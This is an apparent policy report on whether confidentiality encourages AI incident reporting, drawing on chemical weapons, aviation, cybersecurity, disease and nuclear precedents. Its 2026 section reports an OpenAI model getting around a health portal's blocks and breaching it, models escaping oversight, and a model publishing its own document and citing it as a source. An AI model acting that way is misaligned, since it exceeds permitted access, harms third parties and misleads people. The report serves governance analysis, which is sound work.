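| Restricted | Prejudice to the treaty, a state, a company or a person | Routine confidential correspondence, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production technology, inspection reports, details of incidents at plants |
| Highly protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples, process diagrams, site photographs, customer lists |

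The examples are only a guide, because the state that supplies a document chooses its level. States can place their yearly declarations of chemicals and facilities at any of the three levels. If a state sends something that looks sensitive without marking it, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state promptly. Inspectors who find unmarked secrets on site must treat them as highly protected until the state decides otherwise.

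An owner that can choose the confidentiality level of its own documents has a strong incentive to choose the highest. The OPCW limits the harm by having the level determine only how carefully staff must guard a document, not who may read it. Whatever the level, all member states routinely receive the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including their rivals' declarations. The OPCW's confidentiality policy also forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

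An AI body could guard against excessive secrecy in the same way. A reporting state might set the level of protection for each part of its report, but the rules would specify in advance which parts every member receives.

For everything else the OPCW applies the need-to-know principle. Nobody gets access by rank alone, and the Director-General personally makes the final decision on who needs to know what. The secretariat records each time an employee opens confidential material. It must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If asked, governments that receive confidential information must explain how they handle it and name the individuals who have received it.

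A less familiar way to protect material is not to collect it. Chemical weapons inspectors may leave photographs, plans and other documents that they need only for one plant locked up at that plant, and consult them during visits. The secretariat must, as far as possible, store the information it does hold in a form that does not directly identify the facility. An AI body could examine an agent's logs at the developer's office and take away only its conclusions. Hackers could then not steal the logs from the body, but the body would depend on the developer to keep them complete.

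The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons makes very little information public. Its Director-General can release general information that does not concern any particular state, facts about the organisation itself, and unclassified information about a state that has consented to the release. Requests to release anything else go to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, or to the Conference, which includes all of them. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the supplying state sets a limit, and the secretariat cannot lower or remove it without that state's written consent. Even a declassified document needs a separate decision before it can be released.

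The policy is less clear about releasing confidential information to outsiders, such as the United Nations Security Council, when the state concerned objects. One paragraph leaves the decision to the Executive Council or the Conference if the state has not consented. Another requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent to the release, and forbids a state to withhold consent to escape its obligations. Neither paragraph gives anyone the power to overrule an unjustified refusal, so in practice a determined government could probably block release for a long time.

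The OPCW can divide a report into public and classified parts when the state concerned wants publicity. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, it analysed samples at Britain's request. It published a summary confirming Britain's identification of the chemical, but gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report to member states. The public learned the politically important finding without the detail that might help someone repeat the attack. This is the nearest precedent for splitting an AI incident report into a public summary and a restricted technical part.

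#### What happens after a leak

The OPCW is also unusual in having written rules for breaches of confidentiality. It defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whether or not it was intentional or caused harm. The Director-General must investigate every alleged breach, such as a state's claim that an OPCW employee gave a company's process diagram to a competitor. If there is enough evidence for a case, the employee can lose access to information, lose pay or be suspended while the investigation continues.

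The Director-General then writes two versions of the findings. The full version goes to those directly involved, and other states can ask for the version without the confidential details. If the investigation takes longer than three months, everyone entitled to the full version except the people under investigation should get an interim report.

An employee found guilty of a breach faces discipline, and a former employee can lose financial entitlements and any chance of being rehired. International staff normally have immunity from national courts, but the Director-General may waive it for a serious breach so that a member state can prosecute.

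Leaks by governments are harder to punish. The Director-General can ask the government for an explanation and raise the matter with the Executive Council. A standing Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, handles disputes between a state and the organisation. It also handles disputes that the Conference or two states refer to it. The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it issues recommendations, which are binding only if the dispute is between two states that agreed in advance to accept its ruling.

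The company whose diagram leaked has no right to bring a case to the commission and depends on its government to do so. The OPCW annex also provides that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. A chemical firm has little choice about accepting these terms, because its country has joined the treaty and must admit inspectors. An AI developer deciding whether to report voluntarily might find them unattractive, because it would bear the loss from a leak and have no claim against the body that leaked the information.

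### Cybersecurity: labels that depend on trust

Computer security teams exchange warnings every day, often with strangers in other companies and countries, so they need a faster way to limit sharing than formal classification. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a message to show how widely recipients may share it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams, maintains the protocol and published version 2.0 in August 2022.

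- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only. If somebody shares red information at a meeting, it stays with the people in the room.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows recipients to share with colleagues and their organisation's clients who need to know in order to protect themselves. The variant **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** excludes the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within a community, but not through public channels. Unless the sender defines the community, it means people who work in cybersecurity and defence.
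- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit, so recipients may publish the information, subject to copyright.

The protocol is a simple form of originator control. The source chooses the label and may add further restrictions. A recipient needs the source's explicit permission to share information more widely than the label allows, and nobody within the system can overrule the source.

The labels used for an incident could change as the danger changes. In the earlier example, an AI agent enters a hospital's computer systems through an unrepaired flaw in common software. The hospital might first send the technical details, labelled red, to two named engineers at the vendor. Once there was a temporary fix, it could send instructions, labelled amber, to companies that provide cybersecurity services to other hospitals, and those companies could pass them on to their hospital clients. A description of the agent's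 behaviour, labelled green, could go to security teams generally. After the vendor had distributed a repair, the hospital could publish an account labelled clear.

Traffic Light Protocol labels have no legal force. FIRST says the protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and it sets no rules for encryption or storage. A label does not exempt a document from freedom-of-information laws, so if a journalist asks a ministry for an amber document, the ministry has to find an exemption in its own law to withhold it. A court can also order disclosure. Parties can, however, sign a contract that obliges them to respect the labels.

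Teams keep red messages confidential mainly because they fear that if they leak one, they may not get the next. This deterrent works reasonably well among specialists who need each other's warnings repeatedly and can often guess who leaked. It would be weaker in a body of governments, where a leak might come from any of a hundred ministries and expelling a country could deprive the others of its future reports.

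The protocol also doesn't limit how recipients use a report, so a regulator can comply with an amber label and still fine the developer based on the report.

Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels specify who may see a message, but not how to protect it. The OPCW's classification levels specify how a document must be protected, and separate rules govern who may see it. An international AI body would need both kinds of rule, because a permitted reader could still expose attack code by storing it on an unprotected laptop.

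### Where the comparisons break down

The OPCW, WHO and ICAO rules depend on governments holding the important information or being able to compel somebody to produce it. Private companies hold most of the important information about AI. Unlike health ministries, AI developers compete for customers, and a government may want its own country's developer to win. It might classify a report to protect that company from embarrassment, or share a report about a foreign competitor too freely. TLP works better for information held by companies, since they can use it among themselves without asking a government.

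Withholding names protects AI developers less than chemical plants because there are so few leading developers. The OPCW can leave one plant unnamed among thousands, but a report about an unnamed frontier model leaves only a handful of candidates, and technical details may identify which one it is.

However, a body that dealt only with those few companies would miss a growing part of the field. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that existing AI rules were built for a few large laboratories, although developers can now compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. Ansari also distinguishes the developer from the deployer who runs the model, the user, and anyone who later modifies it. If somebody downloads a model, removes its safeguards and causes harm with it, the original developer may have no logs or knowledge of the event. None of the four systems has a ready rule for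 who should classify the report in that case.

The risk of published details being reused in an attack is much smaller in aviation, where an account of a worn bolt mostly helps people replace bolts. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison to AI, but a method for making a nerve agent stays dangerous permanently, which may justify the OPCW's indefinite secrecy. A software flaw often stops being dangerous once users have installed the fix. Faults in AI models can be short-lived or lasting. A company can fix a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and the same attack may work on those for years.

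| System | Who classifies | Who reads | What the public gets | Release against the reporter's wish | Where the analogy with AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Nobody; the rules depend on how the information arrived | National focal points, then the relevant authorities at home | Disease Outbreak News; declared emergencies | Yes, by WHO to other states on set conditions; to the public if the event is already known | A fault in a model on sale worldwide has "spread" from the first day |
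| ICAO | Annex 13 fixes protected types of record | The investigating state and representatives of other states involved | Final accident report | Yes; airlines and manufacturers cannot veto the report, and a national authority can release protected records | The developer, often abroad, holds the evidence |
| OPCW | The supplying state; otherwise the Director-General | All states for compliance data; need to know for the rest | General information; more if the state consents | Unclear; the policy refers to both a political decision and the state's written consent | Inspection is compulsory, and a few developers are easier to recognise than thousands of plants |
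| TLP 2.0 | The sender | Whoever the label allows | Only what the sender marks clear | Not under the protocol; national law may require it | Trust among specialists may not extend to governments that can fine the sender |

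## Does confidentiality make companies report more?

Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report near misses that they could otherwise keep to themselves. It matters much less for incidents that will come out anyway. But most of the evidence concerns pilots and hospital staff, and companies may behave differently. The evidence also usually doesn't separate the effect of confidentiality from that of immunity from punishment.

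### A model of the decision

Suppose a developer discovers that its AI agent went beyond its task in a private test, and nobody outside the company knows. The developer can report the event or stay silent. A simple model, using invented numbers for illustration only, compares how much the developer is likely to lose from each choice.

- L is the company's loss if the event becomes public, for example through lost customers or lawsuits. Here it is 100.
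- p is the chance that a report leaks or that somebody publishes it.
- c is the cost of preparing the report, here 1.
- q is the chance that the event comes out even though the company concealed it.
- F is the penalty for having hidden it, here 50.
- b is the benefit of reporting, such as technical help or goodwill, here 2.

The company reports if the expected cost of reporting, pL + c, is less than the expected cost of silence, q(L + F) + b, which includes the benefit the company gives up by not reporting.

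| Event | Access to reports | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss (q = 0.05) | Public (p = 1) | 101 | 9.5 | Stays silent |
| Near miss (q = 0.05) | Tight (p = 0.05) | 6 | 9.5 | Reports |
| Event likely to surface (q = 0.9) | Public (p = 1) | 101 | 137 | Reports |
| Event likely to surface (q = 0.9) | Tight (p = 0.05) | 6 | 137 | Reports |

With these numbers, the access rule changes whether the company reports an event if the event's chance of coming to light is between about 3% and 66%. Below that range, the company doesn't report even if access is tightly restricted, and above it, the company reports even if everyone can read the report.

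A government that published every report could try to get the company to report the near miss by raising the penalty for hiding it. The penalty, F, would have to exceed 1,880, nearly 19 times the loss from exposure, because the company expects to be caught only one time in 20. The government could instead make concealment harder, for example by inspecting test records or protecting whistleblowers.

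Access also has to be restricted enough to make a leak unlikely. The company won't report the near miss if the chance of a leak exceeds 8.5%, which is a low limit for a database that officials in dozens of countries can open.

Even that figure overstates the effect of confidentiality, because the model assumes that a company that reports in confidence can be exposed only through its report. A journalist or an unhappy employee might still reveal the event. Including that separate 5% risk raises the expected cost of reporting from 6 to 10.75, and the company stays silent. It would report only if the chance of its report leaking were below about 3.7%.

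The model also leaves out punishment by those allowed to read the report. If the company expects regulators to fine it 10 based on its report, reporting costs 16 instead of 6, and the company stays silent even though nothing has leaked. A use limit that barred such fines would remove that cost. A regulator can also offer to waive a penalty for companies that report, which works like raising F because only companies that stayed silent have to pay.

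### What made pilots report

The best-known test of these protections began after a TWA airliner approaching Washington on 1 December 1974 descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to *ASRS*, a paper in which NASA, the American space agency, argues for confidential reporting.

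The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules for American pilots and punishes those who break them, set up a voluntary reporting scheme the following spring. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a report within five days protected everyone involved in a violation from disciplinary action, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The reports went to the FAA itself, which offered anonymity only on written request and as far as the law allowed.

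The scheme produced hardly anything. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust the FAA. They believed the agency had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions.

In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) used a form with a detachable strip for the reporter's name. A NASA analyst could phone the reporter with questions before returning the strip as a receipt and removing any other identifying details. The FAA learned who had written a report only if it described a crime or an accident. According to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites, the number of reports rose about tenfold. It soon exceeded 5,000 a year, while the designers had expected 2,000.

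The FAA had already offered immunity in 1975, so immunity alone cannot explain the rise in reports. The most obvious change was that an outsider now kept the names, but the main pilots' and controllers' organisations also began recommending the system to their members after the FAA agreed to remove airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from anonymity and how much from these endorsements.

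Three years later the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to withdraw the immunity but keep the anonymity. He complained that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Aviation groups protested, a congressional subcommittee held a hearing, and the FAA settled for narrower immunity.

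Since then, only the person who files a report has been protected, rather than everyone involved. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if certain conditions are met. The current version, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), requires that the violation was inadvertent, that the reporter had no other violation in the previous five years, and that the report goes to NASA within ten days.

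| Scheme | Who received the reports | Protection of names | Immunity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss scheme, 1968–1971 | FAA | Dependent on the FAA | Revoked after about a year | Reports fell sharply; the FAA gave up the scheme |
| FAA scheme, 1975–1976 | FAA | On request, within the law | Everyone involved | Few reports |
| ASRS, 1976–1979 | NASA | Yes | Everyone involved | More than 5,000 reports a year |
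| ASRS since 1979 | NASA | Yes, backed by regulation | Reporter only, on conditions | 106,087 reports in 2023 |

Reporting did not collapse when immunity became narrower. ASRS had received about 17,000 reports by 1979 and 500,000 by the spring of 2001, or roughly 22,000 a year between those dates. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 2,068,784 by the end of 2023. Some of this growth has little to do with candour, because reporters can now file online and airlines' internal schemes forward their reports electronically. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly, and it dropped by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

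The near-miss scheme of 1968–1971 is the strongest evidence that immunity matters, because reports all but stopped after the FAA revoked it. But the FAA concluded from that experience that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether the agency could keep their names secret. Both explanations could be right, because a pilot who reports to the regulator needs a promise of leniency much more than one whose name the regulator will never learn.

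Bond wanted anonymity with no immunity at all, which no American aviation scheme has tested. Supporters of immunity expected reports to fall without it. In 1978, only about 3% of ASRS reports concerned incidents that the FAA was pursuing, so most people who reported gained nothing from the waiver. But they couldn't have known that when they filed, and some probably reported in case they needed it.

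ASRS also keeps much less secret than the nuclear system does. It hides who reported, but anyone can search its database of de-identified reports online, and NASA has run searches for news organisations. In one early report, a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night said controllers had cleared him down to 3,500 feet, and he had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the information. That did not require publishing the pilot's name or keeping his account secret. ASRS is therefore good evidence for de-identifying reports but rather weak evidence for closing them to the public.

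ASRS is even weaker evidence about companies, because its reporters are individuals who fear for their licences. When American railways copied the system, with NASA again receiving the reports, companies had to decide whether to take part. Only 23 of about 800 did, according to figures cited by Wei and Heim, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. NASA's reputation for secrecy kept p low, but the benefit b was apparently too small to persuade most companies to join.

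### Hospitals and data breaches

Hospitals, like AI developers, depend on their own staff to report near misses. Wei and Heim cite a study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016) in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons individuals do not report. Wei and Heim draw on Harper and Helmreich (2005) to show that this fear persists even in fully anonymous systems. Staff may suspect that colleagues will recognise the case.

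A finding from Weissman and colleagues (2005) is more directly relevant to AI developers. If a hospital must later pass reports to the government with names attached, people become less willing to report inside the hospital too. Likewise, an AI engineer who expects foreign regulators to see an internal note might write a vaguer one, or none. A confidentiality rule at an international body could therefore affect what a company's own managers find out.

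Wei and Heim do not say how many reports hospitals lose in this way, so the size of the effect is unclear. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting of medical errors left out incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

Data breaches are a better test of how companies behave, because a company that loses customers' data has a strong incentive not to disclose it. American states have responded by requiring notification. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari (2023) found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report.

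Kesari also found a loophole in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies there did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key, even though the key made the encryption useless. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The companies evidently reported little more than the law clearly required. In the model, the exemption reduces F to zero for a whole class of events.

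These figures measure complaints, so they do not show how many more reports arrived, and Kesari did not compare secret notifications with public ones. But the figures suggest that companies respond to a clear duty to report, and the same seems true for medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the American drug regulator's central database.

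Wei and Heim found little research on whether anonymity matters when companies, rather than individuals, have to report. In most compulsory systems they examined, the authority receiving the report knows which company filed it, and some systems make the name public. So companies will report under their own names when they must. Confidentiality matters more where reporting is voluntary, as it would be in Singapore's proposed pilot, or where a duty covers only incidents that caused harm.

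### What AI developers did in 2026

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how one developer behaved when it alone knew about an incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's researchers had been using an internal model to study public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the model, but the model got around the blocks on 18 June. OpenAI said the material the model reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

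OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September came 84 days after the agent first got in. The company found the breach in August, so it had known for between 10 and 40 days and had been unaware for the other 44 to 74. Confidentiality could have shortened only the time between discovery and notice, which was the smaller part of the delay. The government added to the delay because staff checked the mailbox once a day and the agency took five days to alert the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

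Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI therefore reported an event that might never have become known. The model would not predict this if the company expected heavy losses. OpenAI may have thought the breach was minor; Australia's deputy prime minister later called the information "not particularly sensitive". After the Hugging Face attack, it may also have expected investigators to examine its records eventually.

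OpenAI had written only to the Australian government, but two weeks later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to reporters in New York. He said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges. Other developers may well conclude that a private warning to a government soon becomes public and can be used against them. But much of Albanese's criticism was about the delay and the use of a general mailbox, so developers could also take the case as a reason to report sooner.

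#### A promise to publish near misses

OpenAI promised on 16 September, between its e-mail and Albanese's announcement, to publish cases in which its models misbehave, even if nobody is harmed. According to The Standard (2026), the promise covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to public use. OpenAI released six reports with the promise. In one, a model under development put a document of its own on the internet and then cited it as a source. Before the incidents of 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that reviews AI companies' safety practices, had found no framework at OpenAI or four other leading American developers for reporting serious incidents.

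The promise is evidence against any claim that developers will disclose near misses only confidentially. The model sets the loss from exposure at 100, but with its other numbers unchanged, a company would publish a near miss only if that loss were below about 4. The loss could have been that low in the six cases, since none had significant consequences. The benefit of publishing was also unusually large that month, because several incidents had already damaged OpenAI's reputation and the company was arguing that outsiders needed evidence to judge how fast AI development should go.

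The Medicare breach, which had a victim and was far more embarrassing, was not among the six. OpenAI's framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. There is a good security reason for the delay, since the victim needs time to repair the flaw. But it also meant that OpenAI published the harmless cases first, and OpenAI itself decided which cases were harmless. It is too early to know whether the company will keep publishing once public attention fades.

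#### How soon, and how much

Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that his and other governments had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, OpenAI said it would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. It did not commit to a deadline and was waiting to see whether the government would set one, according to The Straits Times. The company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said some governments wanted a deep analysis first, while others wanted to know at once.

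OpenAI's stated reason for waiting is therefore uncertainty about the facts rather than fear of exposure, although few companies would admit to such a fear. Confidentiality could also help when the facts are uncertain, because a developer risks less by sending an unconfirmed suspicion to a few officials than by publishing it and possibly having to retract it. The nuclear guidelines set one deadline for a short report and a later one for a detailed report, which would suit both kinds of government that Lehane described.

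The broadest figures on how developers disclose incidents come from Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems. It counted 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

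Manifold has a commercial interest in making AI agents look dangerous and their makers look secretive. Its count omits incidents that companies have kept hidden and those from the summer of 2026 that nobody had disclosed by the end of October, so the true typical delay is probably longer. However, the 70 days include any time before the company noticed the problem, so the whole delay may not have been deliberate.

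The missing causes are more useful evidence than the delay. Companies that publish an incident usually leave out details another developer would need to check its own model for the same fault. They might include more in reports with restricted access, as countries do in the nuclear system, but there is no comparable set of restricted AI reports to test this.

### The developers' own closed exchange

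AI developers have already set up one confidential channel among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those four are among the companies that have signed its agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Future of Life Institute:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that somebody could exploit, such as a way to make a model ignore its safeguards;
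- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Under the model, the arrangement should suit a developer well because, as in the nuclear operators' own exchange, no reader can fine the company and each member can receive warnings in return. The four companies signed even though they compete, which shows that they see some value in closed sharing. The Future of Life Institute says the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear, and outsiders could not judge how much the companies share unless the Forum released at least a yearly count of messages.

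The agreement also doesn't clearly cover incidents. An AI agent that breaks into a government portal may reveal a dangerous capability, but members don't have to describe the event, the victim or the company's mistakes under the three categories. NASA noted a related weakness in airlines' internal schemes, where an organisation may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

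The Forum keeps its exchange apart from reporting to governments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, states that the Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It also advises against information-sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. Keeping the two separate is reasonable if engineers would otherwise hesitate to warn each other about a newly found flaw, but several rival companies could then know about a dangerous fault before any government does.

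## Does confidentiality make states report more?

A company's report reaches other countries only if a government sends it, and governments have their own reasons to withhold it. The best evidence that confidentiality makes governments share more concerns intelligence about other states' violations. The evidence on how governments report their own mishaps is weaker, but it suggests that keeping reports from the public would not be enough, because governments are often most afraid of other governments seeing them.

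### What a government risks

Suppose a Chinese developer finds that one of its AI agents has accidentally broken into an American hospital's network, and tells its own government. If the Chinese government warns the US government, the hospital can shut the agent out sooner, but US officials may not believe the break-in was an accident. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a policy brief, warns that without a reporting system governments could mistake small AI failures for deliberate attacks.

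The developer could also lose foreign customers because of the warning. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the American side in AI talks with China. On 20 November he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official would have to expect the report to strengthen that argument and perhaps lead to a ban on the model, and other countries would copy the ban. The report's account of the cause might also contain design details that American rivals would want.

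If US intelligence agencies had noticed the agent first, the United States would instead worry that the evidence it needed to complain to Beijing might show which Chinese networks the agencies were watching.

Keeping the report from the public would help with only some of this. It would spare both governments bad headlines and might keep third countries from learning of the incident. It would not reduce suspicion or rivalry in Washington, because the report is meant for the US government to read.

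### Intelligence about other states

The last of these fears is exposing what intelligence agencies know. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal that another state is breaking international rules but hold back because the evidence would expose their own sources and methods.

For example, if a government publishes a satellite photograph of another country's secret reactor, that country learns how much the satellite can see and can hide its next site better. If the government keeps the photograph to itself, nobody else can act on it. Sharing the photograph with an international organisation that can keep secrets can avoid both problems. The organisation can compare the photograph with its own inspectors' findings and ask to visit the site, without publishing it.

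The IAEA became much better at this in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The agency then began using more intelligence from member states. In February 1993, its board saw American satellite photographs in a closed session. The photographs supported the inspectors' suspicion, based partly on their own samples, that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste.

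Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better able to protect intelligence, member states shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities in the world fell.

This is stronger evidence than anything from the nuclear incident reporting system, which has always restricted access and so offers no comparison. But other things besides protection changed in the 1990s. The Cold War had ended, governments had learned from Iraq what inspectors could miss, and the agency gained wider inspection rights. Any of these changes could have led states to share more or discouraged them from building weapons in secret. There are also few cases to study, because few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons.

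The larger difficulty in applying this study to AI is that its states were reporting on other states. A government that shares a satellite photograph of a rival's reactor wants the rival to face the consequences, and needs secrecy only to protect its satellite. If a government reported an incident at one of its own AI developers, it would face the consequences itself, and keeping the source secret would not help because everyone would know where the report came from.

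The argument therefore applies best to AI reports from countries that have been attacked. A government that caught a foreign AI agent through covert monitoring might report it to a secretariat that could keep the method secret. The argument applies less well to a case like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because Australia learned of it from OpenAI, not from a secret source.

#### Beyond nuclear weapons

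The nuclear study became the chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* in Carnegie and Carson's book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). They make the same argument there about nuclear organisations, and they extend it in other chapters to war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment.

In war crimes cases, the secret information is also usually intelligence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a rule that let governments give prosecutors confidential information as a lead, which prosecutors could not disclose without the consent of the government that provided it. This form of originator control let prosecutors look for other evidence that they could use in open court.

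Trade and investment disputes are closer to AI, because the sensitive information often belongs to a company. A government that accuses another of subsidising its steel industry may need its own steelmakers' prices and costs to prove the damage, and those steelmakers don't want foreign competitors to see the figures. The World Trade Organization's dispute panels can adopt special procedures to protect such information. An AI body would need similar protection for details of how a model works. But here too, governments are mostly complaining about somebody else, so these disputes don't show that a government would volunteer its own companies' failures.

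#### What secrecy costs

The arrangement has two drawbacks, according to Carnegie and Carson. It conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness, and it gives the states that supply the information a subtle form of leverage. A government with many satellites can choose which violations to reveal to the organisation. It could report a rival's secret reactor and stay silent about an ally's, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence would have trouble noticing the pattern.

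The same could happen with AI incidents. The United States and China have large intelligence services and most of the leading developers, so they would probably know about more incidents than anyone else. A secretariat that relied on their confidential reports might receive a lot of information about each country's competitors.

In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) criticised the IAEA, writing that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing the architecture of its inspection system without explaining the changes to outsiders, including member states. Secrecy about individual photographs is easier to defend than secrecy about how the agency uses them. An AI body could keep individual reports confidential and still publish its rules for checking them and how many it received from each type of source.

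Acton (2014) points out in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence sharing also carries risks for both sides. Agencies may lose a source through a leak, and the organisation may lose its reputation for impartiality if the intelligence is wrong or selective. Acton nevertheless considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations of an international rule can weaken it, because governments learn that more states are breaking the rule than they thought, and each violation looks more threatening to the violator's neighbours. States that enforce the rules and understand this danger therefore publicise violations selectively.

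If an AI body published a long list of incidents in which developers had ignored agreed limits, other developers might conclude that nobody takes the limits seriously. But a secretariat could use this argument as an excuse to hide failures, and there is no evidence yet that publicity has this effect in AI. The publicity about OpenAI's agents in 2026 was followed by more promises of disclosure.

### Disease outbreaks

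Outbreaks are a better comparison for a domestic AI incident, because the government that reports one also suffers the consequences. After India reported plague in the city of Surat in 1994, several countries suspended flights and some blocked Indian goods. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and South Africa reported it at once. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

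*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) presents a mathematical model of a government deciding whether to report an outbreak when its evidence is private and uncertain. Reporting may bring medical help but also trade sanctions. Staying silent avoids the sanctions for now but makes a large epidemic more likely.

Some sanctions in this model encourage reporting. If other countries restrict trade only with countries that admit to an outbreak, a government can avoid the restrictions by staying silent. If they also restrict trade with countries they suspect of hiding one, silence offers less protection, so the government has less to lose by reporting.

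The model also shows why better laboratories may not lead to more reports. Other governments find a report more convincing if it comes from a country with reliable tests, so they may impose harsher sanctions. The South African case fits this well. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, likewise argues that improving surveillance is not enough, since governments also weigh the trade and travel barriers a report may bring.

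For AI, the first result suggests that countries which buy foreign models could influence reporting without a treaty by demanding extra tests of models from any state that never reports an incident. States would then no longer see silence as safe. The second result is a warning about AI testing institutes, because a government with excellent testers will find more faults, and each fault it reports will be more believable and possibly more damaging to it.

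This research supports limiting the consequences of reporting more than it supports secrecy. The foreign governments that impose travel bans are also the ones that need the warning. WHO can keep a notification confidential for a time, as its rules normally require, but the reporting government will fear bans again as soon as other states learn of the outbreak. A promise from those states not to overreact would help it most. The International Health Regulations restrict unnecessary travel and trade barriers, yet many states went beyond WHO's advice during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and again over omicron.

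States also sometimes conceal outbreaks for reasons other than fear of trade losses. The first SARS cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report to WHO until February 2003. Embarrassment at home and slow communication between provincial and national officials may have mattered as much as trade. China also had no clear duty to report, because the rules at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The amended regulations cover a much wider range of events, so reporting since then reflects a change in the law as well as any change in governments' fears.

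### Declarations about biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention offers a different test because its members can choose whether to make their reports public. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and in 1991 they expanded the exchange. Each state should file by 15 April, though nobody punishes those that don't. The reports should cover, among other things, the state's high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, vaccine factories and any unusual outbreaks of disease.

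By default, only the other member states can read a declaration, but a government can publish its own on the convention's website. The United States has published its declarations since 2010, and several European countries also publish theirs, but most states that file keep theirs closed.

Many members don't report even though they can keep their reports closed to the public, which suggests that fear of public scrutiny is not the main obstacle. About a third of members filed in a typical year in the mid-2000s. Participation has since grown to more than half, but a large minority still file nothing.

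Restricting access is evidently not enough to make states report, but it may still help, because some of the states that file closed declarations might stop if they had to publish them. The states that publish are mostly rich democracies with domestic press scrutiny and plenty of officials to fill in forms, so their openness is weak evidence of how Pakistan or Egypt would respond to a rule requiring publication.

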